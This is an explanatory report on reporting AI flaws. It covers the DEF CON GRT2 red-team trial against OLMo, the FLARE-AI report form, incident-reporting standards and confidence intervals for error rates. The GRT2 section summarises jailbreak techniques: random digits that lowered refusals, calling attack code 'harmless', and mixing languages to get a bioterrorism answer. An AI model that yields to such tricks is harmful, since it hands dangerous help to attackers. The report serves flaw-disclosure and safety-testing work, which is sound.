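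McGregor and colleagues report that during the DEF CON trial, a participant showed the OLMo model readily giving legal advice, some of it wrong. The vendor's representatives then changed the model card to disclaim that use. Under the common use clause, a panel could bring legal advice back into scope if many people kept asking for it. The disclaimer would then still warn users, but it would not be a complete defense for the vendor.

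The clause only partly solves the problem of low promises. It can add a use to the card, but it doesn't determine how well the system should perform in that use. If a vendor has never stated how accurate its chatbot's legal advice should be, the panel has to choose an accuracy level itself. People may dispute its choice, just as they may dispute the "implicit policy" that Longpre and colleagues include in their definition of a flaw.

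Showing that a use is common may also be difficult. The best evidence for an online chatbot is in the vendor's usage logs, but there may be no complete record of how people use a model they download. Mistral released its 7B model as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another, so Mistral could not know everything people did with it.

More seriously, the panel considers harm only after finding that the use is common. Few people may ask a model for help making a weapon, but one success could do more damage than a lot of bad legal advice. A report that the model gave such help could fail at the first step unless the vendor has promised that the model will refuse. McGregor, Anoke and Judd suggest a better way to decide which uses a card should cover, which is to weigh how likely each use is against the likelihood and severity of harm. They would have vendors list claimed and disclaimed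 uses until the two lists covered most or all likely uses.

To keep track of uses, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a Common Use Enumeration (CUE), modeled on the list of software weakness types. It would arrange uses in a hierarchy, from broad fields such as computer vision down to specific tasks, and give each a number such as CUE-001. Each entry would include a description of the use, the types of model involved, possible risks, known examples and a history of changes. A body representing several interest groups would run the list, and vendors could cite its numbers in their cards. This would make cards easier to compare, and reporters could point to a recognized use instead of having to argue that it exists. But the proposed entries don't include how many people use a particular model in that way, which the panel would need to know.

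### Who would appoint and pay the panel?

Several policy proposals call for outside experts to audit AI systems, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee suggest that panels of the same experts could hear CFD appeals. Disputed reports would also give the experts a starting point for their audits. This would avoid the need for a separate appeals panel, but whoever arranges the audits would decide who the experts are and how they are paid. If vendors choose and pay their auditors, the people judging an appeal will depend on one side for future work.

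The existing models for the panel have a similar weakness. Cattell and Ghosh cite the appeal and mediation services of Bugcrowd and HackerOne, two companies that run bug bounties. Both hear complaints from hackers but are paid by the companies the hackers complain about. Government funding would avoid this conflict but create another, because some reports will concern political speech, and officials would be paying the people who decide whether a chatbot is biased against their party. The mixed body that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose for the CUE may be a better candidate, if it also appointed the panel and collected a fixed fee from all participating vendors.

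The cost depends on how many appeals there are. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee expect few, because vendors and reporters settle the vast majority of CVE cases directly. But AI Village notes that the US National Vulnerability Database already can't keep up with the reports it receives, and expects statistical arguments about a model's intent to take longer and create a larger backlog. This seems more realistic for a general-purpose model. Even the malware appeal, which involves a numerical claim and a fairly clear notion of error, could require specialists to examine hundreds of files by hand. Charging reporters for that work would shut out most independent researchers, whereas charging vendors for each appeal they lose would at least give them a reason to accept sound reports early.

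## What happened when hackers tried flaw reporting at DEF CON?

AI Village first tried Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD) at DEF CON in August 2024, at an event called Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2). At the first Generative Red Team, in 2023, roughly 2,200 people tried to make eight language models break their own rules, and one bad answer was enough to score. This time the organizers wanted reports that a developer could act on. *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) described the aim as developing a process for writing and sharing bug reports, similar to the one for ordinary software. Cattell told Axios the week before the event that no one had done this before.

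### The setup

Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), combined with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful prompts and answers. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, which works with Ai2 on OLMo's safety, played the part of a company receiving reports and decided which ones justified changing the model card. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, reporters earned a bounty if their report led to a change in the card.

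The organizers wrote OLMo's model card for participants to challenge. McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the event, call its claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable". The organizers described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and gave checkable figures, such as a refusal rate of at least 95% for toxic questions about members of minority groups. They also left out a lot of detail so that participants could look for omissions as well as errors.

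Participants sent prompts to OLMo through a website or a programming interface, then wrote a report arguing that the answers contradicted the card or showed that it needed an addition. AI Village's *Rubric* lists three things for judges to grade:

- Significance: whether the report describes a violation of the card that warrants changing the card or the model.
- Consistency: whether published tests already cover the behavior, and if so, whether the report agrees with them.
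- Evidence: whether the participant gathered enough data, and gathered it soundly.

The ideal report described a violation that no published test had covered. Judges demanded stronger proof from anyone who disputed an existing test result.

Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to McGregor and colleagues. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's own review, puts the total at $7,850, paid to 48 people, or about one in ten participants.

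### Why one bad answer wasn't enough

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the participant had offered a single example of a known kind of failure, such as one prompt that got past the filter, as proof of a systematic flaw.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* shows the problem with such reports. If a system works properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 tries to find a failure. McGregor, Anoke and Judd add that a model with a 99% refusal rate will still produce billions of toxic answers. A company that had to treat each one as a vulnerability might have to disclose billions of prompts with the same underlying cause.

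Hackers were used to proving a vulnerability with one working attack. Before the event, the organizers had ranked several strategies by difficulty, with finding a hazardous use at the easy end and finding systematic ways around the filter near the hard end. The vast majority of reports still concerned the filter. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, a security-focused developer from a UK government department recalls concentrating on a universal jailbreak and realizing later that ordinary contradictions of the card would probably have been easier to find.

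After half a day of judging, the organizers changed the rules. They raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the card, and added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts. They then rejudged all the existing reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

The $50 bounty kept participants interested, but it also gave them a reason to mass-produce jailbreaks. At the end of the first day, the organizers stopped paying it for jailbreaks, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if the participant showed a more general failure. McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies keep a limited reward for single examples. They base this largely on one participant, who they believe would have given up without the early $50 payments.

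### The security engineer and the policy researcher

McGregor and colleagues call that participant "the security engineer". His winnings match those of Dustin Farley, who wrote AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. Farley was used to reporting weaknesses in websites but was new to language models. After one of his first reports, the judges asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and compare its failure rate with the rate he had observed. He went to their table and asked what a model card was.

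By the end of the first day, Farley had submitted six reports and won four $50 bounties. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m. The judges wanted still more data, so he added prompts showing what worked, what worked better and what didn't. He had found that scattering random digits through a harmful request made the model less likely to refuse it. The organizers added to the card that such noise could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%, which means about three times as many got through.

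Farley's other $500 report showed that the model was more willing to provide code for attacking websites if the user called the code "harmless". He also won seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out. Another of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

"The policy researcher" was evidently Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Shea-Blymyer also began with a jailbreak, mixing languages to get an answer about bioterrorism that the model had refused to give in English. But after asking an organizer how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, Shea-Blymyer decided that the real task was to attack the model card.

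The card did not mention legal advice. Remembering a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT, Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo about laws that did not exist. In one prompt, Shea-Blymyer requested a summary of an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada for a case about food trucks, and OLMo supplied a bill number and description. The judges called eight such prompts promising but said they needed 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The report won the prize for best single submission. The organizers added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

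Shea-Blymyer combined two of the strategies that the organizers considered easiest: finding a hazardous use and looking for a past incident that the model could repeat. This did not require a jailbreak. Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in another document that participants were not given, so the flaw was partly a gap in the event's paperwork.

The trial showed that a report could lead to a change in a document, but not that the change protected anyone. McGregor and colleagues say the new warning makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat the court-filing incidents, but they did not test this. The warning did not stop OLMo from inventing laws, and the lawyers in the two incidents had used ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

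### Who settled disputes?

Accounts of the event differ on who settled disputes between participants and the vendor. Beforehand, AI Village promised that independent experts would decide them. A flowchart in its guide for participants showed the vendor panel judging reports and a group of event organizers hearing appeals. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues wrote that an "independent adjudication panel" had mediated disputes.

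The vendor panel appears to have made the decisions. McGregor and colleagues describe a panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, assisted by volunteer ombudspeople who took the participants' perspective, talked through problems, and helped them improve their reports. They don't mention any power for the ombudspeople to overrule the panel, and neither they nor Farley and Shea-Blymyer mention appeals. Farley and Shea-Blymyer both describe revising their reports after feedback from the judges.

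Longpre and colleagues cite the study of the event and the CFD proposal for their account. Cattell and colleagues did propose an independent panel, but they were describing a trial that had not yet taken place. Longpre and colleagues probably confused the plan with what happened.

There is no sign that the trial tested CFD's main protection against a vendor that rejects sound reports, though an appeal body may have been available and gone unused. The security engineer was frustrated when the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. As far as the record shows, he could complain only to the people who had made that decision.

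### What the organizers learned

McGregor and colleagues describe six challenges, concerning tools, workload, documentation, the system under test, difficult decisions and expertise.

The organizers had three months to plan the event and combine four existing pieces of software. A big advantage of the resulting system was that it logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures and hide the successes. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. But participants had no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable missing tool. The organizers offered automated scoring instead, but it confused participants more than it helped them.

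Judging was slow because each report was a scientific argument that needed something like a small peer review. The judges used quick checks to eliminate weak reports before fully reviewing the rest. Even so, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop throughout the weekend. They also ran what amounted to a help desk, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without it. A company receiving reports online could replace some of this help with templates and published examples. It could also use reporters' track records to decide whose work to read first, but that would put newcomers such as Farley at a disadvantage.

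The organizers' experience supported CFD's rules that a card should state the system's purpose and cover the whole system. While processing reports, they discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than refusing automatically. OLMo could fail to follow those instructions, which made jailbreaks easier.

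Participants couldn't see this setting, and many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected it. The measured failure rates therefore apply to the system at the event and may be too high for one that blocks flagged requests outright. The discovery was still useful for flaw reporting because it showed that a vendor can introduce a flaw by connecting two sound components badly.

The judges could not settle some decisions on technical grounds, because the danger of a request could depend on who made it, and whether an image or statement is legal or acceptable can depend on the country. The judges also needed specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. Legal experts happened to be available for the reports about law.

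After Shea-Blymyer's jailbreak, which used Japanese and Korean, the judges had trouble grading foreign-language answers and required all reports to be in English. That was reasonable for a weekend event, but a company with users around the world and the same rule would ignore the flaws its own staff are least likely to notice.

### Should vendors list allowed uses or forbidden ones?

The legal advice report also raised the question of how a vendor should set limits on a general-purpose model. McGregor and colleagues distinguish two approaches. With "denylisting", a vendor allows every use except those it has found unsafe and forbidden. With "allowlisting", it names the uses it supports, and users should assume that all others are off limits.

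Most language model developers use denylisting. They advertise a model's generality and disclaim particular uses as problems emerge, as the organizers did with legal advice. Allowlisting is closer to safety engineering, in which people gather evidence that a system is safe for a specific purpose in a specific setting. McGregor and colleagues think a combination of the two is probably ideal.

Denylisting leaves much of the work of finding hazards to users and volunteers. Allowlisting shifts more of it to the vendor, but it could also weaken flaw reporting. If Ai2 had listed only summarizing and translation as supported uses, it could have rejected the report on legal advice as out of scope, even if many people were asking OLMo about the law. CFD's common use clause would matter more under allowlisting.

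McGregor and colleagues also advise vendors to forbid any use if they can't judge flaw reports about it, and to train the model to refuse it. For example, a vendor without access to lawyers would train its model to decline legal questions. Training the model to refuse is more useful than a disclaimer alone because it changes what the model does, but people would also lose any good answers.

### A friendly vendor

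Conditions at DEF CON were unusually favorable to flaw reporting. Ai2 wanted people to find flaws, had promised more than its model could deliver, and paid people who showed where it fell short. OLMo is one of the most open language models, so Ai2 had few secrets to protect, and the organizers planned to publish everything soon after the event. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a company would respond to a report that threatened its sales, or how long a flaw should stay private. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that when to disclose flaws remains an open question.

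There was also no comparison group of similar hackers using an ordinary bug bounty form or an email address, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement in the reports came from CFD and how much from money and personal coaching. People from the organizations that ran the event and judged the reports wrote the main study, and prizewinners wrote the two most detailed participant accounts. CSET called the focus on process and rigor "a step in the right direction", but Shea-Blymyer works there.

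The strongest result, though modest, is that people with no background in testing AI could learn within a weekend to support a claim about how often a model fails. Farley, the top earner, had never heard of model evaluations before the event, according to DEF CON Franklin.

In *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village later reported two further problems. The organizers had assumed that the tests behind the GRT2 model card were accurate, but found that faulty tests could give false assurance. A report that contradicts a card may therefore reveal a bad test rather than a change in the model's behavior. The organizers also found that the reports from the first two events were in formats that vendors would struggle to use on a large scale.

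### Later trials

AI Village announced a third Generative Red Team for DEF CON in August 2025. This time, participants would earn bounties for finding errors and gaps in the tests used to write model cards. In June 2026, AI Village's program page still carried a notice that the event would run online "in about a month" and listed no results.

The FLARE-AI project ran a more similar test in the summer of 2025, when Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to report real flaws they had already found. This tested how easy the form was to use, but no vendor ruled on the reports. GRT2 appears to be the only public trial so far in which outsiders found flaws, reported them against a model card and received a decision.

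## What should a flaw report contain?

At DEF CON, the judges could tell participants in person what their reports were missing, but an online form has to include the right questions from the start. Longpre and Appel proposed a standard template for this in 2025, called the AI Flaw Report. They drew on software security and on groups already collecting AI failures, including the AI Incident Database and MITRE.

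### The 2025 template

The template covers seven kinds of information, each with a different use for the recipient:

- System and version: the developer can test the right model and check whether other versions do the same thing.
- Time: staff can look for the conversation in their logs and, if the user couldn't see a version number, work out which version was running.
- Description: the person doing triage can decide which team should read the report and whether it repeats an earlier one.
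- Steps to reproduce: an engineer can confirm the flaw, then use the same steps to check a fix.
- Policy violated: the developer learns why the reporter considers the behavior a flaw, and can accept or dispute that reason.
- Priority tags: staff can sort a long queue before reading every report in full.
- Frequency: the developer can tell a rare mistake from a pattern.

Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of flaws in a model's outputs include how often relevant prompts produce the bad result. The reporting site would fill in some of the other fields automatically.

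A common format could also reveal transferable flaws, which one system shares with others. If reports about two companies' chatbots list the same steps and the same bad output, anyone who sees both can recognize the shared flaw.

One fixed list of questions doesn't suit every flaw, however. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* notes that the relevant information depends on whether the flaw has already harmed someone and whether an attacker is involved. Reporters needn't explain what an attacker would need, for example, if no attacker is involved. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues designed their form, FLARE-AI, to be quick to fill in but still let developers validate, triage and reproduce a flaw.

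### What existing forms ask for

Before finishing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and the OECD. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, of which between 4 and 20 were required. The table compares seven of these systems with FLARE-AI.

| Form | What it is for | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
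|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| OECD framework | Incidents and hazards in any system | 7 | 29 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
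| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system, mainly attacks | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A longer form doesn't always collect more information. OpenAI also has a form for reporting content, which has 12 to 15 fields. By the survey's count, it collects 8 kinds of information, while OpenAI's seven-field Bugcrowd form collects 11.

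Many forms also leave out details that developers say they need. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, has different modes, and is available through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, the version, how the person accessed it and where they were located, since laws vary by place. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has made the flaw public or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

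Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine provide some way to make a report public, and eight have a stated process for coordinating with other organizations. These eight include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

The survey describes 12 prominent systems as the researchers found them between July 2025 and January 2026. One of them, the OECD's, is a framework that some governments use internally, not a form the public can submit.

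### Whom did FLARE-AI's designers consult?

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, 14 were academics, six came from incident databases and similar collections, four from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC, and three from bug bounty platforms. The rest worked for safety, policy and standards groups. Each expert answered questions relevant to their work: which fields were missing or unnecessary, which to require, how to word and order them, and how recipients wanted to get reports.

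Some of the resulting changes were small but sensible. The first version asked about "real-world" incidents, which confused people, so the designers asked instead whether harm had already occurred. They renamed "policy violations" as "potential policy violations" because the original label sounded as though the reporter was admitting to one. They also added an "unknown" option so that people who couldn't identify the model wouldn't have to guess.

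Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organizations were North American or European. Twelve of the 14 academics came from universities where FLARE-AI's authors work, so they may have been more sympathetic than other academics. Everyone consulted was an expert, although the form is also meant for ordinary users. The consultation is therefore good evidence about what confuses specialists, but not about whether ordinary users would finish the form.

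### FLARE-AI, step by step

A reporter goes through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions: Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in. Going by the names of the four kinds, the answers combine like this:

| | No use to someone with bad intent | Someone with bad intent could use it |
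|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Hazard report | Vulnerability report |
| Harm has occurred | Real-world incident report | Security incident report |

This spares reporters from learning the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability, but the questions can still be hard to answer. Longpre and colleagues published a sample report about a researcher who extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models. The sample's answer to whether harm has occurred is "yes", apparently because the loss of secret information was counted as harm. Another reporter might have called the same finding a vulnerability.

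Next, the reporter selects the affected system and can add contact details. The form then shows only the fields that suit the type of report. Reporters choose the kind of harm before writing the main description, because the designers found that this order helped reporters decide what to describe. When a reporter selects a product, the form links to its published policies, so the reporter doesn't have to search for the rule the product may have broken.

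A flaw report has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. A full report can have up to 30 fields. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, the policy it violates, supporting files, and a session identifier that lets a developer find the conversation in its logs.

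FLARE-AI requires less than the 2025 template did. According to Longpre and Appel, the template required each report to list the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violated, but FLARE-AI makes both optional.

The finished report is a JSON file, a text format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also links related pieces, such as a model and the company that made it. FLARE-AI can convert reports into the formats that particular recipients expect, so a security team and an incident database can use different categories.

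In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests the developer of any model the reporter has named, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases if someone has been harmed. The reporter can change the list or send nothing. The system keeps no central store of reports, which gives attackers less to steal.

Automatic routing depends on the reporter naming the right system, which is easy to get wrong. The published sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model, but the results in its description concern two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI would still receive the report, though its staff might start by testing the wrong model.

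### Reports that are illegal to send

Child sexual abuse material needs a separate reporting channel because possessing or sending it can be a crime, even for someone trying to report it. A researcher who attached an image to prove that a generator had produced it could break the law, and so could the company that received it. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form, though Google's vulnerability program directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

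If a reporter answers "yes" to the third question, FLARE-AI blocks the ordinary submission and explains which authorities to contact. The child safety experts suggested that the reporter instead send two reports, one with the evidence to a specialist body, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and one without prompts, images or detailed descriptions to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues chose to block these reports entirely. This is legally safer, but the developer can't learn about the flaw in its model through FLARE-AI.

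### A report about a medicine dose

Suppose a pharmacist finds that an invented chatbot, HomeHelp, sometimes confuses teaspoons with tablespoons when parents ask about a children's fever syrup. A tablespoon holds three times as much. Her report might look like this:

| Field | What the pharmacist writes | Required by FLARE-AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name and email address | An identifier, but not contact details |
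| System | HomeHelp 3.2, free phone app, used in Ireland | Yes, though not every detail |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 9:40 p.m. | Yes |
| Type | No known harm, no use to an attacker: a hazard | Yes |
| Impact | Physical harm to children | Yes |
| Description | Asked how much syrup to give a four-year-old, the chatbot says one tablespoon (15 ml). The label says one teaspoon (5 ml). | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | Start a new chat and paste in the attached question, which quotes the label | No |
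| Frequency | 7 wrong answers in 20 new chats | No |
| Policy | HomeHelp's help page promises to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist | No |
| Severity | High for an individual child, unknown for society | No |
| Disclosure | Not yet public | No |

If she filled in only the required fields, HomeHelp's staff would know that the chatbot got a dose wrong but not what she had typed. They would have to make up their own question, which might not trigger the mistake. Even with her exact question, the chatbot was right 13 times out of 20, so an engineer who tried it three times would have about a 27% chance (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65) of seeing three correct answers, and might close the report. If she also filled in the frequency field, the engineer would know to keep trying.

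The policy field lets the pharmacist point out that HomeHelp had promised not to give doses for children at all, so even the 13 correct answers broke its policy. Without that field, HomeHelp could reply that every chatbot makes mistakes. The developer could fix the violation by training the chatbot to refer parents to a pharmacist, even if it never learned to tell the spoons apart.

If a parent had followed the advice and a child had become ill, this would be an incident report, and the pharmacist would need to describe what happened without identifying the child.

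This example also shows a side effect of the safeguards for abuse material. The designers made the guidance appear when reporters select certain categories of harm, including harm to children, because people may not classify abuse material as sexual content. The pharmacist could therefore see a warning unrelated to cough syrup or fever medicine. Catching a dangerous attachment is worth one irrelevant warning, but it would help if the wording made clear that she could continue her report.

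### Short forms or detailed ones?

The pharmacist would probably like to stop after six fields, while HomeHelp's engineers would like all 30. Longpre and colleagues encountered this conflict throughout their consultation. Security researchers warned that long forms with many required fields would discourage reporting. Developers wanted structured categories, details of how the reporter had accessed the model, and automatic links to the conversation. Some also wanted the reporter's country, because they have legal duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

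Developers would also like to know whether a flaw comes from the training data, user feedback or the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. But academics pointed out that outsiders often can't tell, especially when the model is closed. The pharmacist, for example, knows that the chatbot confuses two spoons but can't find out why.

FLARE-AI compromises by requiring little, hiding irrelevant questions, and highlighting useful optional fields. It offers menus for common answers and text boxes for anything unusual. Longpre and colleagues accept that this may not be enough and that some recipients will have to ask the reporter for more details.

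A developer can't ask an anonymous reporter for a missing prompt, so anonymity and short forms work badly together. FLARE-AI's designers made contact details optional but encourage people to give them. A form could also reasonably require the exact prompt whenever a report concerns a chatbot's answer, with an "unknown" option for people who no longer have it. Pasting in a prompt takes a few seconds, and the report may be useless without it.

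Easy forms could also leave recipients with too many reports. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says reporting schemes have to manage a flood of issues, many of them not serious. Security researchers in the consultation expected many near-duplicate reports, in which slightly different prompts produce much the same output. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for identical text. Since FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, its recipients would probably have to do this comparison themselves.

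### The AI Vulnerability Database and the OECD framework

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public collection of AI failures, grouped under security, ethics and performance. It accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities, so the pharmacist could submit her finding before any child was harmed. Its form has about as many required fields as FLARE-AI's. AVID can publish the report, but the survey found no process for passing it to HomeHelp or to other companies whose chatbots might make the same mistake.

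The OECD designed its reporting format mainly for governments. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD collection of product recalls, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept a criterion if at least three of the sources used it or if it added something essential. This left 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. According to the OECD's summary, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the mandatory ones include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and how the AI system was connected to the incident.

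Bieringer and colleagues found no fields about attackers in the OECD's format, probably because none of the four sources came from software security. A criterion that only security teams use was unlikely to appear in three of the four.

The framework suits its purpose of letting governments compare incidents across countries and spot risky kinds of system. If many countries used it, officials might notice that chatbots were misstating doses in several languages. It isn't designed to show developers how to correct a problem, and HomeHelp's engineers would still need the pharmacist's prompt to do that. Perset and colleagues suggest that some regions may want extra guidelines on causes and mitigations.

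### An international standard in progress

The OECD asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into a standard, now numbered ISO/IEC 25870. Work began in July 2025. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements in five groups, the largest of which covers the incident and the harm. The draft is compatible with the OECD's version. Garris has also compared it with reporting systems for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and consumer products, so it may eventually fill some of the gaps in the OECD's framework.

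The scope seems to have grown between the original proposal and the working draft. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870* presents the proposal as covering incidents "that have occurred". The working draft's definition includes events that "can result in harm", with a note that near misses count. A parent who measured out a tablespoon of syrup and then checked the label could therefore report a near miss. It is less clear whether the pharmacist could report the chatbot's general tendency, because the draft still defines an incident as an event.

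ISO lists the standard as an approved work item, and a working group has prepared a draft. It must go through three more draft stages before publication, which Garris says is targeted for October 2027. The standard will specify only what a report contains. The draft does not specify who must report an incident, when they must report it, who receives the report or who runs the system.

New formats keep appearing. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, introduced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that SAFE uses the style of RFCs, the documents in which engineers describe internet standards. FLARE-AI's ability to convert between formats will matter more if no single format becomes the standard.

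### FLARE-AI since July 2026

FLARE-AI's public demo does less than the paper describes. In the paper, reporters can automatically send a report to any of dozens of organizations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre explained in the launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (July 1, 2026), that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the demo suggests recipients and produces a file that the reporter has to download and send. The site also lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each, which could help people even if no more organizations agree to receive reports directly.

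The best-documented connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review each report. If it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes.

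This helps someone who finds a security hole in several products, but it helps the pharmacist much less, because a wrong dose isn't normally a security vulnerability and her report needs to reach HomeHelp. FLARE-AI's strongest known connection is therefore for security flaws, which already had the most reporting channels.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. When security researchers tried the form in 2025, Longpre and colleagues learned which words and fields caused trouble, but they did not publish a comparison with people using other forms. They name reporting rates, triage and coordination as subjects for future research. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. One form might save a lot of time, but only where the routing works.

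Researchers could fairly easily test whether the form helps reporters by giving similar people the same flaw and having half use FLARE-AI and half use the developers' own forms. Measuring its effect on repair is harder because FLARE-AI keeps no central record of reports, so developers would have to disclose when each one arrived, whether they accepted it, and when the flaw was gone.

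## How much evidence shows a flaw when outputs vary?

A chatbot can answer a question correctly and get the same question wrong a minute later. A screenshot of the wrong answer, if genuine, proves that the mistake is possible. It doesn't show whether the mistake happens once in three tries or once in a million, and it may leave out earlier messages that steered the chatbot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such an example an "existence proof". They value existence proofs for revealing problems nobody had thought of, but argue that comparing two systems' safety requires valid measurements.

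One case is enough if the output must never occur. A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages breaks its developer's promise of privacy the first time it happens. Cattell and colleagues call such failures "not-even-once" incidents. A developer can also announce beforehand that one case will be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered its top prize of $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation.

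Most promises about a model allow for some mistakes, so a reporter has to show that the mistakes are too frequent.

### Six wrong answers in 50

The pharmacist who caught HomeHelp confusing teaspoons with tablespoons got seven wrong answers in 20 chats, but all seven were to the same question. Suppose HomeHelp had come with no promise to refer parents to a pharmacist, and its model card had instead listed an error rate below 5% for answers about children's doses. To test that figure, she writes 50 different dose questions and asks each in a new chat. Six answers are wrong, a rate of 12%.

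That is more than twice the promised limit, but 50 questions is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. Statisticians design the calculation so that, over many samples, about 95% of the ranges contain the true rate. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

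(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the pharmacist, this comes to (0.158 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or about 5.6% to 23.8%. The whole range is above 5%, so by this method HomeHelp has broken its promise.

HomeHelp could reply with the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. This interval excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as hers, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For her result, the interval starts at about 4.5%, so HomeHelp might have kept its promise. The verdict therefore depends on the method used. The usual error bars, which many AI researchers report, start even lower.

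| Method | 6 wrong in 50 | 60 wrong in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error bars | 3.0% to 21.0% | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| Exact binomial | 4.5% to 24.3% | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| Wilson | 5.6% to 23.8% | 9.4% to 15.1% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on 80,000 simulated test sets for which they knew the true rate. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The exact interval never falls short of 95%, but it is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative.

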